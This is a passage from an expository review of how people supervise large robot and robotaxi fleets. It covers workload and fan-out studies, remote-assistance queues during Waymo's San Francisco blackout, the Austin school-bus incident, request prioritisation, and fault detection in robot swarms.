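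The workload figures are uncertain for several reasons. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for visual workload, even though the job depended heavily on sight. They did the same for speech in half of the shifts. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. They had trained the workload algorithm on people who supervised a single simulated aircraft. Stress also seems to have raised the algorithm's estimates of physical effort, so not all of the errors made the job look easier.

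The estimates don't fully match what the commanders remembered. One commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose robots and each had to be picked by hand. In one case, a mistake could have launched a real drone instead of a virtual one near the safety crew. During a shift the researchers cite as an example of this problem, only about 2 percent of estimates showed overload.

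Other team members also helped the commander by watching for hazards, changing batteries, relaying messages and running the software that assigned robots. The study therefore shows that one expert can direct about 100 robots, some of them virtual, when a crew looks after the machines, but not that one person can run such a fleet alone.

Adams and colleagues judged success by whether the commanders completed their missions. They didn't test how quickly the commanders noticed faults, how many they missed or whether a smaller swarm would have been easier to control. A commander could complete a mission and still overlook a drone drifting towards a bystander.

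### Awareness falls while output rises

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured what supervisors know about their fleet. Six drone pilots, five of them licensed, wore headsets that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of a city. They supervised simulated drones that inspected five buildings and could take over a drone or change its route. Each pilot completed seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Three times in each mission, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening and what would happen next.

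| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Knew which buildings had active drones (0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Knew how many buildings had finished surfaces (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Workload reported by the pilot (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

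The questions about drone status covered how many drones had stopped, why, and how many would soon stop. Awareness of these facts fell most as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10. Knowledge of which buildings had active drones improved, but this may be because the question got easier, since "all of them" is often a good guess with 15 drones and only five buildings.

Larger fleets still inspected more points in total, about 198, 382 and 482 (the last row multiplied by the number of drones). A manager who looked only at output would choose 15 drones, even though pilots with that many knew much less about which drones were in trouble. Points per drone may also have fallen partly because there were only 532 points to inspect.

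Xu and colleagues used the fan-out formula to choose the fleet sizes. They estimated, from trials with three other pilots and the planned rate of faults, that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fan-out of 10.6, which they describe as an upper limit because real flights would add delays and risks. At these rates, five drones would take up 47 percent of a pilot's time and ten would take up 94 percent. Awareness dropped sharply between these two sizes, as the 70 percent rule would predict. Fifteen drones would need 141 percent, so the pilots could not have given every drone the attention it was expected to need.

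With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to finish the buildings sooner, but with 15, most left the drones to the autopilot and responded to alerts, which is called supervision by exception. One licensed pilot considered five comfortable and ten "pushing it". The study is too small to establish a precise limit, and crashes in the simulator had no consequences.

### Boredom, trust and alarms

Handling exceptions saves effort but requires vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long time. Cummings and Mitchell tested software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators had less to do but still overlooked drones that needed a new plan, and the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 percent. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator wasn't busy with another task, so overwork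 alone can't explain the delays.

These experiments don't show how people cope with a fleet that rarely needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted half an hour and the *FleetScape* missions seven minutes. The OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, but the algorithm never rated the workload as too low. A supervisor of reliable robots may watch for a whole working day and see only one serious fault.

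Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended changes to the schedule. Following a recommendation removed one conflict but sometimes created another, and operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the busier session, their drones waited longer in the queue than the drones of operators who had the same timeline without the advice. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance. The experiment shows that advice can distract operators from the fleet, but it didn't measure how often they accepted bad advice.

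Too little trust also creates extra work for the supervisor. Olsen and Wood's participants interrupted robots that didn't need help, and the OFFSET commander who couldn't rely on the software had to select robots one by one. Fan-out therefore depends partly on whether the supervisor's trust matches the automation's reliability. A software update that improves a fleet might even increase the supervision it needs until people learn what the fleet can do.

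Alarms can direct a supervisor to robots that need attention, but a larger fleet sets off more of them. If each robot raises one false alarm an hour, a supervisor of 120 robots gets two a minute. Checking them at 15 seconds each takes half of the supervisor's time. Sycara and Lewis describe tests with simulated rescue robots in which alarms improved performance, but showing only the oldest alarm worked less well than listing them all. When the faults took different lengths of time to fix, operators recovered about as many robots with the quickest fix shown first as with the full list, and they missed fewer victims. That order would be dangerous if the slowest fault to fix were also the most urgent.

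### What interfaces can improve

A good interface can raise fan-out by reducing the time a person spends finding a problem, understanding it or entering a command. In the OFFSET exercise, group commands and automatic selection of robots seem to have saved the most time, since both commanders said that choosing individual robots added to their workload. They also found it tiring to answer colleagues while immersed in the virtual town, a problem that a new display would not solve.

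Supervisors need to look closely at one robot without losing sight of the rest. An early version of *FleetScape* automatically zoomed in on a selected drone, turned the map and followed it. Pilots got to the drone faster but lost track of the mission, so the designers replaced this with a gentler zoom. Pilots used the three-dimensional model most. They checked a list of drones for alerts, and used a flat map when the model was hard to read. Several wanted to plan routes before take-off or to control drones in groups, such as all those at one building. Xu and colleagues recommend prioritizing dangerous combinations of problems, such as a low battery and a lost GPS signal on the same drone.

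Neither *FleetScape* nor the OFFSET study compared its headset with an ordinary screen, so they don't show how much the three-dimensional view contributed to performance. Walker and colleagues did test their predictive display in a direct comparison. People who used it with a delay found almost as many targets as people who had no delay, and the difference could be due to chance.

The display predicted each robot's position by assuming that it would keep its current speed and direction. This is reasonable for simulated robots that move at a constant half a metre per second in an open field, but it would be much less reliable for drones that change their routes to avoid one another. A supervisor could also mistake a predicted position for a measured one, so Walker and colleagues drew the predictions as lighter shadows ahead of the robots.

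## When robots ask people for help

A supervisor who can't watch every robot can supervise by exception, letting the robots report their own problems. A small staff can then oversee a large fleet, as long as few robots need help at the same time. Driverless taxis provide the clearest public record of how this works on ordinary days, and of what happened one evening when hundreds of cars had the same problem.

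### Requests as a queue

When a robot's software has low confidence in what to do next, it sends a request for help, usually with camera images. The robot waits until a person is free to look at the scene and answer, then checks the answer against its sensor data and proceeds. A team shares these requests, so it makes more sense to treat them as a queue than to use fan-out, which applies to a single supervisor.

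A robot's behavior while it waits for help matters as much as the length of the wait. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car that waits in the middle of a junction holds up other traffic until someone responds.

The load on the team is:

load = requests per second × seconds per request ÷ number of staff

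Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of people the requests keep busy. The staff can keep up on average if the load is below 1, but if it is above 1, requests arrive faster than people can answer them.

The table compares an ordinary day with a local power cut for a team of 70. The request rates and answer times are invented.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,000 | 829 |
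| Each car sends a request every | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Requests per second | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Seconds of staff time per request | 20 | 20 |
| People needed | 33 | 138 |
| Load on 70 staff | 0.48 | 1.97 |

On the ordinary day, more than half the team is idle at any moment. During the power cut, there are just over a quarter as many cars, but they need four times as many people.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car doesn't send another request. Seventy people can answer 3.5 requests a second, so each of the 829 cars gets an answer about once every 237 seconds. It spends 100 of those seconds driving and 20 getting help, which leaves 117 seconds in the queue. At any moment, about 480 cars would be stopped. Cars in other cities would wait too if they shared the queue.

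Sharing a queue normally shortens waits considerably. If requests arrive at random and each person is busy 90% of the time, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of three minutes with separate queues, but only about one second when 70 people share one, because a car then waits only if all 70 are busy. This calculation assumes that requests are independent, so a shared queue protects a fleet against requests that cluster by chance, but not against a power cut that makes hundreds of cars need help at once.

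### Waymo's pool of assistants

Waymo's remote assistants, about 70 of whom are on duty, share a queue of this kind. According to Waymo's reply to a Senate inquiry, about half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. After answering a request, an assistant returns to a "work assignment pool" and takes the next request, which may come from any car. If one centre has an outage, software moves its work to another.

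Requests from Waymo's cars range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software matches each request with an assistant certified for that type, so fewer than 70 people can answer the harder ones. Only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and deals with the police. Tesla's remote operators also work from a queue and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. Unlike Waymo's assistants, they may drive the car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

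Waymo says its cars receive advice from a human assistant "a matter of seconds" after requesting it, on average, including transmission and the assistant's review. Transmission in both directions typically takes half a second or less. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. Counting requests would therefore overstate how much work people do.

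Waymo's fleet had 3,000 cars in February 2026. By November, it had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, all of which had been recalled (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the invented rate for an ordinary day, that fleet would keep 50 people busy, or 71 percent of a team of 70. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling as its software improves, and says it will adjust staffing to match. But if it staffed for average demand, a sudden surge in requests could still overwhelm the team.

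### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described its response in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published soon after the blackout, says the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was young, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

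For the first few hours, the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and assistants took longer to respond. Some cars waited at junctions for a response, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 pm. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

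Waymo cautions that not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights. The total may include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or routine events such as a crowded merge, and it isn't always possible to tell whether a car needed help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalling, but that figure counts stops. The 829 cars in the area averaged nearly two stops each.

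The 96 percent figure doesn't show that the stops did little harm, because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off would count as a stop that ended well. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. According to SFCTA's account of the hearing, at least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the blackout.

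The cars could usually handle the junctions themselves. Waymo reported in a blog post that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are not entirely separate, since the software determined when a car asked for confirmation and where it waited for the answer. But each request was a reasonable precaution for one car at one junction, and only someone looking at the whole fleet could see that there were too many.

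Calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders also backed up. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars. As a result, the people best placed to tell Waymo which car was blocking a fire engine had trouble getting through when it most needed to know.

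### Cars that block one another

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possible reason for the delays: some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. Suppose car A stops at the front of a lane, with B, C and D behind it. If D's request reaches an assistant first, the answer is useless because D has nowhere to go. By the time D can move, the scene may have changed and D may have to ask again. Helping A first could free all four.

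Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry and warns that they can cause "spiraling delays" beyond those a staff shortage would produce. He presents this as speculation about Waymo, whose filing doesn't describe the order in which assistants took requests.

Smith also questions how to classify a car that pauses in a traffic lane when a human driver wouldn't. Waymo's system is rated level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, where a car must be able to reach a safe condition without a person's help. Smith argues that a car that waits in the lane for an answer may belong at level 3, where the system can still depend on a person. This matters for a fleet because cars that can always get out of the way by themselves don't block traffic when many are waiting for help.

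### Reducing the load

An internal alert now warns Waymo staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information and reduces the number of requests. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, says that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

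In the invented example, if marking the region cut each car's requests from one every two minutes to one every ten minutes, the 829 cars would need 28 people instead of 138. To reach the same load by hiring, Waymo would need about 350 assistants on duty, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

The alert matters because a queue can build up quickly. In the example, the queue would nearly reach its full length within about five minutes of the surge, while Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend service. The real surge may have built up more slowly, and the 829 cars entered the area over those 11 hours, so there were probably fewer at once. Even so, an alert in the first few minutes could have given the company most of an hour to act.

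Marking a region replaces hundreds of confirmations with a single decision. Those confirmations were meant to catch a car's mistakes in judging a junction, and cars that skip them lose that protection. A mistake in the marking could also affect every car in the region. Waymo has not published results on how its cars behave at dark traffic lights without the confirmations.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also limits the load on its remote staff by adjusting the size of its active fleet. It monitors how busy they are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Taking cars out of service too late can make matters worse, though, because a car that is already stuck can't drive itself to a depot.

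These measures wouldn't prevent every mass stoppage. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars again stopped in San Francisco's traffic lanes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor says that the cars struggled with growing crowds and traffic. Gazetteer SF reports that Waymo cited unplanned road closures, and that some cars ran out of battery power and needed towing. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that on 18 November cars stopped at flooded streets and Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. One passenger couldn't reach customer support and guessed that it had too many calls, but customer support is separate from the service that advises cars. Neither report attributes the stoppages to a backlog of requests, and a quick answer would do little for a car with a flat battery or no passable road.

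### What companies disclose

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles how they use remote assistance. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to say how often their staff help the vehicles. It also criticises Waymo for being the only company of the seven to use overseas staff, and for letting them hold a local driving licence instead of a US one.

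Waymo replied that request rates are trade secrets, and that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance because the cars resolve most requests themselves. This is a fair objection to measuring autonomy by requests, but it doesn't apply to the number of requests that people answer, which a city would need to know to judge whether the staff can cope. In the blackout, the cars stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for confirmation rather than resolving the matter themselves.

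We can't calculate the load from the published staffing figures without knowing the request rate. If 3,000 cars each needed 20 seconds of help every half hour, 70 assistants would have a load of 0.48. If the cars needed it every ten minutes, the load would be 1.43 and the service would not work. Since the service works on ordinary days, the load must normally be below 1, but outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity there is.

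The inquiry also compared average one-way transmission delays, which ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. One company, May Mobility, gave a worst case of 500. Markey's office argues that such delays could make staff's advice outdated, and notes that Waymo's delay is two thirds longer to its overseas centres than to its US ones. Waymo counters that network layout matters more than distance, since its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. It adds that the car avoids collisions by itself, without help from assistants.

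An extra tenth of a second each way would matter to someone steering a car remotely, but much less to someone who takes several seconds to study a picture, and less still when the car has spent two minutes in a queue. Markey's letter asked how long a car waits, on average and at worst, before a person begins to deal with its request. Waymo gave an average for the whole exchange but no worst case, which is the figure that would show how the system performs in an emergency.

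Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was working on legislation. The autonomous vehicle companies had all assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote helpers. His office doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas.

### A wrong answer in Austin

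On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law therefore required other drivers to stop, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next.

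An automated car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, though nothing suggests they were automated. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the incident.

The car had acted correctly until a human's answer led it to do the wrong thing. The answer arrived while the bus was still loading, so a shorter queue would not have helped. Markey's office says the assistant may have had no US licence or may have been looking at outdated images. The NTSB's account so far supports neither explanation, and it places the assistant in Michigan, not the Philippines. It doesn't include what the assistant could see or how long they looked.

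In a large fleet, even a low error rate can produce frequent mistakes. In the invented example, assistants ordinarily answer 100 requests a minute. If one answer in a thousand were wrong, the fleet would receive a wrong answer every ten minutes. Many would do no harm, and a car can reject a suggestion that conflicts with what its sensors detect. But that safeguard is weakest when the car has asked for help because it can't interpret its sensor data. It can refuse to drive into a cyclist it has recognised, but it has less basis for rejecting a wrong "No" when it has asked whether the lights on a bus are active.

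Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, checks a sample of their work and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake. These checks improve later answers but don't catch a wrong one before the car acts on it. The software could require a second person to confirm riskier answers. For example, if a car has stopped for what may be a school bus, a "yes" keeps it there but a "no" lets it proceed, so only a "no" would need confirmation. This would use more staff time, but only for a small class of requests.

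### Ranking robots for scarce help

When there are more requests than people, software has to choose which robot gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice for robots that also learn from the help they receive. Its software gives every robot a priority score at each time step and sends available people to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is available. A person who takes control of a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that they don't keep switching.

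One research team's scoring rule gives first priority to robots that are stuck and need a person to reset them, then to robots that are uncertain, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. The software can estimate uncertainty by running several neural networks trained on different parts of the data and measuring how much their chosen actions differ. To estimate risk, it uses another network that predicts the probability that the robot will soon need a reset.

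Suppose two people look after four robots, and the software counts uncertainty above 0.5 and risk above 0.3 as grounds for help:

| Robot | Stuck | Uncertainty | Risk | Order of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | First |
| B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 | Second |
| C | No | 0.2 | 0.6 | Third |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

Robots A and B get help at once, and robot C has to wait. If C gets stuck while waiting, it moves ahead of any robot that is only uncertain.

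Early in training, the rule leaves stuck robots idle because they are still so unskilled that they would soon get stuck again after a reset. People instead spend their time demonstrating the task to a smaller number of robots. Because all the robots share one control program, each demonstration can improve the whole fleet.

Hoque and colleagues tested the rule on 100 simulated robots, with ten computer programs as supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. They measured "return on human effort", which is essentially the number of tasks the fleet completes for each unit of supervisor time. Their rule scored up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives, which included choosing robots at random and putting uncertain robots ahead of stuck ones. Fleets using it also completed the most tasks in all three settings.

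The hand task showed a drawback of always helping stuck robots first. The robots dropped the cube more often under this rule than under some of the others, and the researchers suspect that prompt resets gave them more chances to drop it. Similarly, a fleet operator who quickly restarts all stopped robots may see more failures if nobody has fixed what made them stop.

In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms push blocks to target positions. The rule again did best, but only by a small margin. One reason is that people may choose any of several equally good moves. A network trained on their choices will seem uncertain between those moves, so the robot asks for help it doesn't need.

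The 8.8-fold gain is a poor guide to what a robotaxi company could expect. It comes from simulations without human supervisors, and it includes the benefit of robots learning from the help. The model also assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly, can switch robots without delay and are all equally skilled. It further assumes that the robots are independent, but in the blackout the cars shared a cause of trouble and may have blocked one another.

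A robotaxi ranking would also need to account for harm to other people. Return on human effort counts finished tasks, so a car stuck in a quiet side street would rank about the same as one stuck in front of a fire station. After the blackout, Waymo told the city that it had created a system for prioritising operational problems, but the ranking method isn't in the public account of the hearing.

### Later approaches

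Some later research treats choosing which robot to help first as a scheduling problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) concerns software agents but also reviews work on robots. It notes that serving the most important request first is best if only a person can supply what is missing, every answer takes equally long, and the agents have nothing else to do.

Suppose a car blocking an ambulance has a weight of 10, a car in a parking bay has a weight of 1, and each answer takes 20 seconds. If the person helps the blocking car first, it waits 20 seconds and the parked car waits 40, for a weighted total of 10 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 240. The opposite order gives 1 × 20 + 10 × 40 = 420.

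The rule can fail when robots' situations change while they wait. Dahiya and colleagues (2022) model each robot as a "restless bandit", a mathematical problem named after slot machines that keep changing whether or not anyone plays them. Under certain conditions, software can calculate an index of how much attention to each robot is worth at that moment, then send help to the robot with the highest index. Costen and colleagues (2024) instead have robots bid for help. Their method weighs the immediate benefit against the chance to learn how well a particular operator performs.

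In the paper's model, an agent can keep looking for the answer after asking a question, and withdraw the question if it finds one. Waymo similarly says that its cars resolve most of their requests themselves. A queue of 100 requests may therefore include many that will soon disappear, and a person's time is better spent on the others.

Robots can also learn to ask at better moments. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt an exploring robot's requests to its progress and the results of earlier help. The paper leaves the case of several robots competing for one operator's attention to future work. A robot that learned alone might ask whenever help was useful to it, without accounting for the delays this causes other robots.

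Software can also consider the demand for human help before it sends out a robot. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) studies deliveries by robots that sometimes need help from hospital staff, who also carry items themselves. When a delivery request arrives, the software simulates assigning it to a person and to each idle robot, taking into account the help that robots already on their way will need. If the options are tied, it chooses a person. A robotaxi company could use a similar forecast to hold cars back from an area where its assistants are already overloaded.

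## Detecting that a fleet is going wrong

A robot can request help only when its own software detects a problem. In the San Francisco blackout, each Waymo car could detect that a traffic light was dark, but not that hundreds of other cars were requesting the same confirmation. Operators therefore also need software that searches the whole fleet's data for problems that no robot has reported.

### Three kinds of fault

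A fault in one robot's hardware or software, such as a worn motor, can also affect healthy robots. Lau and colleagues (2011) describe swarms that try to gather at a target. If the motors of one or a few robots partly fail, those robots can hold back the whole group, delaying it or keeping it from arriving. *Bugs with Features* (2025) explains that the other robots stay with the slow ones because most models of group movement treat every detected neighbour as healthy. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, adds that a partly failed robot is especially disruptive if it can still communicate.

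In a faulty interaction, each robot works as designed but the robots fail as a group. For example, two carriers may meet at a doorway and each wait for the other to go first. This is a fleet-level anomaly, which is abnormal group behaviour that may not appear in any single robot's data.

In a common-cause failure, many robots fail together because they share software, data, a network or surroundings.

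A robot may stop in an aisle because its motor has failed, because it and another robot are waiting for each other, or because a new map shows a wall that doesn't exist. The operator would need to repair the robot in the first case, change the right-of-way rule in the second, and withdraw the map in the third. If a technician replaces the robot when the map is wrong, the replacement will stop in the same place.

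### Four detectors

Software can look for these faults by making four kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Inputs | Computation | Output | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot with its own model | Commands and sensor readings | Gap between predicted and actual readings | A robot that isn't responding as expected | Dead computers, mistakes in the model |
| A robot with its peers | Several robots' movements or results | How unusual each robot is | The robot that differs from the rest | Faults that most robots share |
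| Behaviour with written rules | Logs and a list of rules | Whether each rule holds | The broken rule, and often the robot | Anything the rules omit, false or missing data |
| The fleet with its normal performance | Throughput, spacing, requests for help | Distance from the normal range | A time or area with abnormal figures | Small faults, and the cause of large ones |

Suppose a robot sets its wheels to drive at 1 metre per second for five seconds. Its model predicts that it will travel 5 metres, but its laser scanner measures 4.2. The gap is normally below 0.3 metres, so a gap of 0.8 makes the software raise an alarm. The gap alone doesn't show whether a wheel slipped or the scanner is faulty.

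A robot whose computer has lost power can't report anything, so another computer has to detect the failure. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes software that trained 96 physical robots at once. It detects a crashed control program through a regular check that the program is running, or through a failed message delivery. When one robot lost the link to a motion sensor, it took 13 minutes to return to work, including an 11-minute restart, while the rest of the fleet continued. A check that a program is running can miss a robot that is stuck but still broadcasting.

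Peer comparison doesn't need a model of correct behaviour. In Lau and colleagues' method, robots that gather objects share their results with their neighbours, and each checks whether its own result is unusually poor. This works only when the robots have similar jobs and can measure their results often.

Written rules can give more precise alarms. *RoboFACTS* (2026), a framework for experiments with many robots, compares what each robot is doing with a written declaration of what it should be doing. Its developers simulated groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots, and in 120 attempts they gave one robot a fault they had also seen in real robots, such as an outdated position or the wrong mission. The software rejected all 120 of these attempts and accepted all 60 fault-free ones. It named only the faulty robot in 115 cases and also named a second robot in the other five. In three of those five, a ground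 robot on the wrong mission had pushed its neighbour. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 60 attempts are far too few to show how often false alarms would occur in a fleet that runs all day.

Some rules apply only to the group. Suppose four drones may transmit a combined total of no more than 900 bytes, and each transmits 240. Together they transmit 960 and break the rule, but this can't be detected from any one drone's figure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) tested a limit of this kind in 400 simulated missions. A single drone's measurement was no better than chance at indicating whether the group had exceeded the limit.

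Missing data can also make a broken rule look satisfied. If jamming cuts off one of the four drones, the figures that reach the software add up to only 720 bytes. In the paper's jamming test, a central monitor wrongly reported that two rules were satisfied. A version that kept track of missing data reported "unknown" for both, which at least gives a supervisor a reason to investigate.

Measures of the whole fleet can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule to detect. *One bad apple can spoil a robot swarm*, from the Saudi university KAUST, describes monitoring swarms with control charts, a method from factory quality control. The software calculates measures of the swarm from the robots' relative positions, learns their normal range and raises an alarm when the measures fall outside it.

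The same method could monitor throughput. Suppose a warehouse fleet of 1,000 robots normally completes 1,000 trips every ten minutes, with a standard deviation of 50. A common alarm threshold is three standard deviations from the average, here below 850 trips. A jam that stops a fifth of the fleet would cut the total to about 800 and set off the alarm. A jam that stops a tenth would not, and the loss of one robot would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. A fixed average would also cause false alarms on a quiet night, so the software needs an expected figure for each hour. Forecasts of robot traffic like those from Amazon's *DeepFleet* models could help supply it. Waymo's alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights also relies on a whole-fleet measure.

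### An immune-inspired detector

*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) describes robots that detect faults by comparing peers. They treat common behaviour as normal and rare behaviour as a sign of a fault. The method is based on the immune system, which has to tolerate the body's own abundant cells while attacking rare invaders.

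The researchers simulated 20 small wheeled robots in a square arena three metres wide. Each robot could sense others up to a metre away and recorded six yes-or-no answers about each one. The table shows invented answers for a swarm that has gathered in a group and for one member whose motors have failed.

| Question about the observed robot | Most robots | Robot with failed motors |
|---|---|---|
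| Has it had a neighbour within 15 cm for most of the past 10 seconds? | Yes | Yes |
| Has it had a neighbour 15 to 30 cm away for most of that time? | Yes | Yes |
| Has it covered more than 15% of the distance possible at full speed? | Yes | No |
| Does it turn while moving more than 5% of the time? | Yes | No |
| Does it do so more than 5% of the time with neighbours nearby? | Yes | No |
| Does it do so more than 5% of the time with no neighbours nearby? | No | No |

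Because sensors are noisy, the robots share their answers and use the majority's answer to each question. Each robot counts how many of its neighbours show each of the 64 possible patterns of answers and feeds the counts into a simulation of two types of immune cell. Effector cells promote an attack, and regulatory cells restrain it. If a pattern is rare, effector cells come to dominate and the robot classifies the pattern as abnormal, but if it is common, regulatory cells can dominate and the robot tolerates it. Cells that respond to one pattern also respond, more weakly, to similar ones, so a robot that differs slightly from the majority is less likely to be classified as abnormal than one that differs in several ways.

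Each robot repeats this classification ten times a second. After nine seconds, it decides whether each neighbour was abnormal for most of that time. The robots then spend one second voting. Once a robot has received more than five votes about a neighbour, it records the result and passes it to the rest of the swarm. The robots clear their lists and start again, so a robot can stop being classed as faulty if its behaviour returns to normal.

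Tarapore and colleagues gave one robot one of seven faults while the swarm performed one of five tasks. They ran each combination 20 times, for ten minutes per run, and measured how much of the time the swarm identified the faulty robot.

| Fault | Share of time detected in four simple tasks |
|---|---|
| Failed motors, or obstacle sensors that gave maximum or random readings | 89% |
| Obstacle sensors that detected nothing | 55% |
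| Wrong distances and directions to other robots | 32% |

In the fifth task, collecting items and taking them to a base, the swarm identified robots with the first six faults 84 percent of the time on average. It almost never identified a robot that misjudged the positions of others, because robots didn't use the sensor that locates other robots for most of the task. A missed fault of this kind does no harm until the robot needs the sensor. In other cases, the healthy robots hid the fault by moving out of the faulty robot's way. A supervisor might then see a fleet that works well but is less able to tolerate a second failure.

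The swarm treated healthy robots as normal 97 to 99 percent of the time. Some false alarms came from robots whose hardware was fine but whose behaviour was unusual because they wandered for up to two minutes before finding the flock. False alarms stayed at about 1 percent or less when all the robots gradually switched from one task to another, and rose to about 3 percent just after the researchers removed the items the robots were collecting. These rates usually mean less than one wrongly suspected robot at a time in a swarm of 20, but would mean 10 to 30 in a fleet of 1,000.

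Detection was also slow. In preliminary tests, the swarm took an average of 51 seconds to identify a faulty robot, and 127 seconds when the robots' clocks were a few seconds out of step. That is fast enough to send a worn robot for repair, but not to prevent a collision.

### Physical robots and later methods

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, tested the approach on seven wheeled robots with several sensor and motor faults. The robots reliably detected faults in one another during three common swarm tasks, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation. This shows that the approach can cope with real sensors, but the test was too small to show how it would perform in a large fleet.

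Both experiments introduced faults suddenly, but motors usually wear out gradually. O'Keeffe's method, also based on the immune system, is meant to detect this decline. Each robot records five-second patterns of its speed, turning rate and power use. A pattern's score rises if the robot keeps repeating it and falls if other robots show it too. A high score raises an alarm. The robots can also share a library of patterns from past faults, and a new pattern scores higher if it matches one in the library.

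O'Keeffe simulated up to 20 robots and rated each part from 1 (perfect) to 0 (completely worn out). The method was meant to detect wear at 0.75. In tests with one worn robot among ten, it typically detected motor wear between 0.40 and 0.53 without the library, and between 0.54 and 0.60 with it. This was later than intended but usually early enough, since robots began to get stuck on the way back for repair only when wear went undetected until about 0.3. Swarms using the method collected 70 to 97 percent as many items as swarms whose software knew exactly how worn each part was and called robots in at the best moment.

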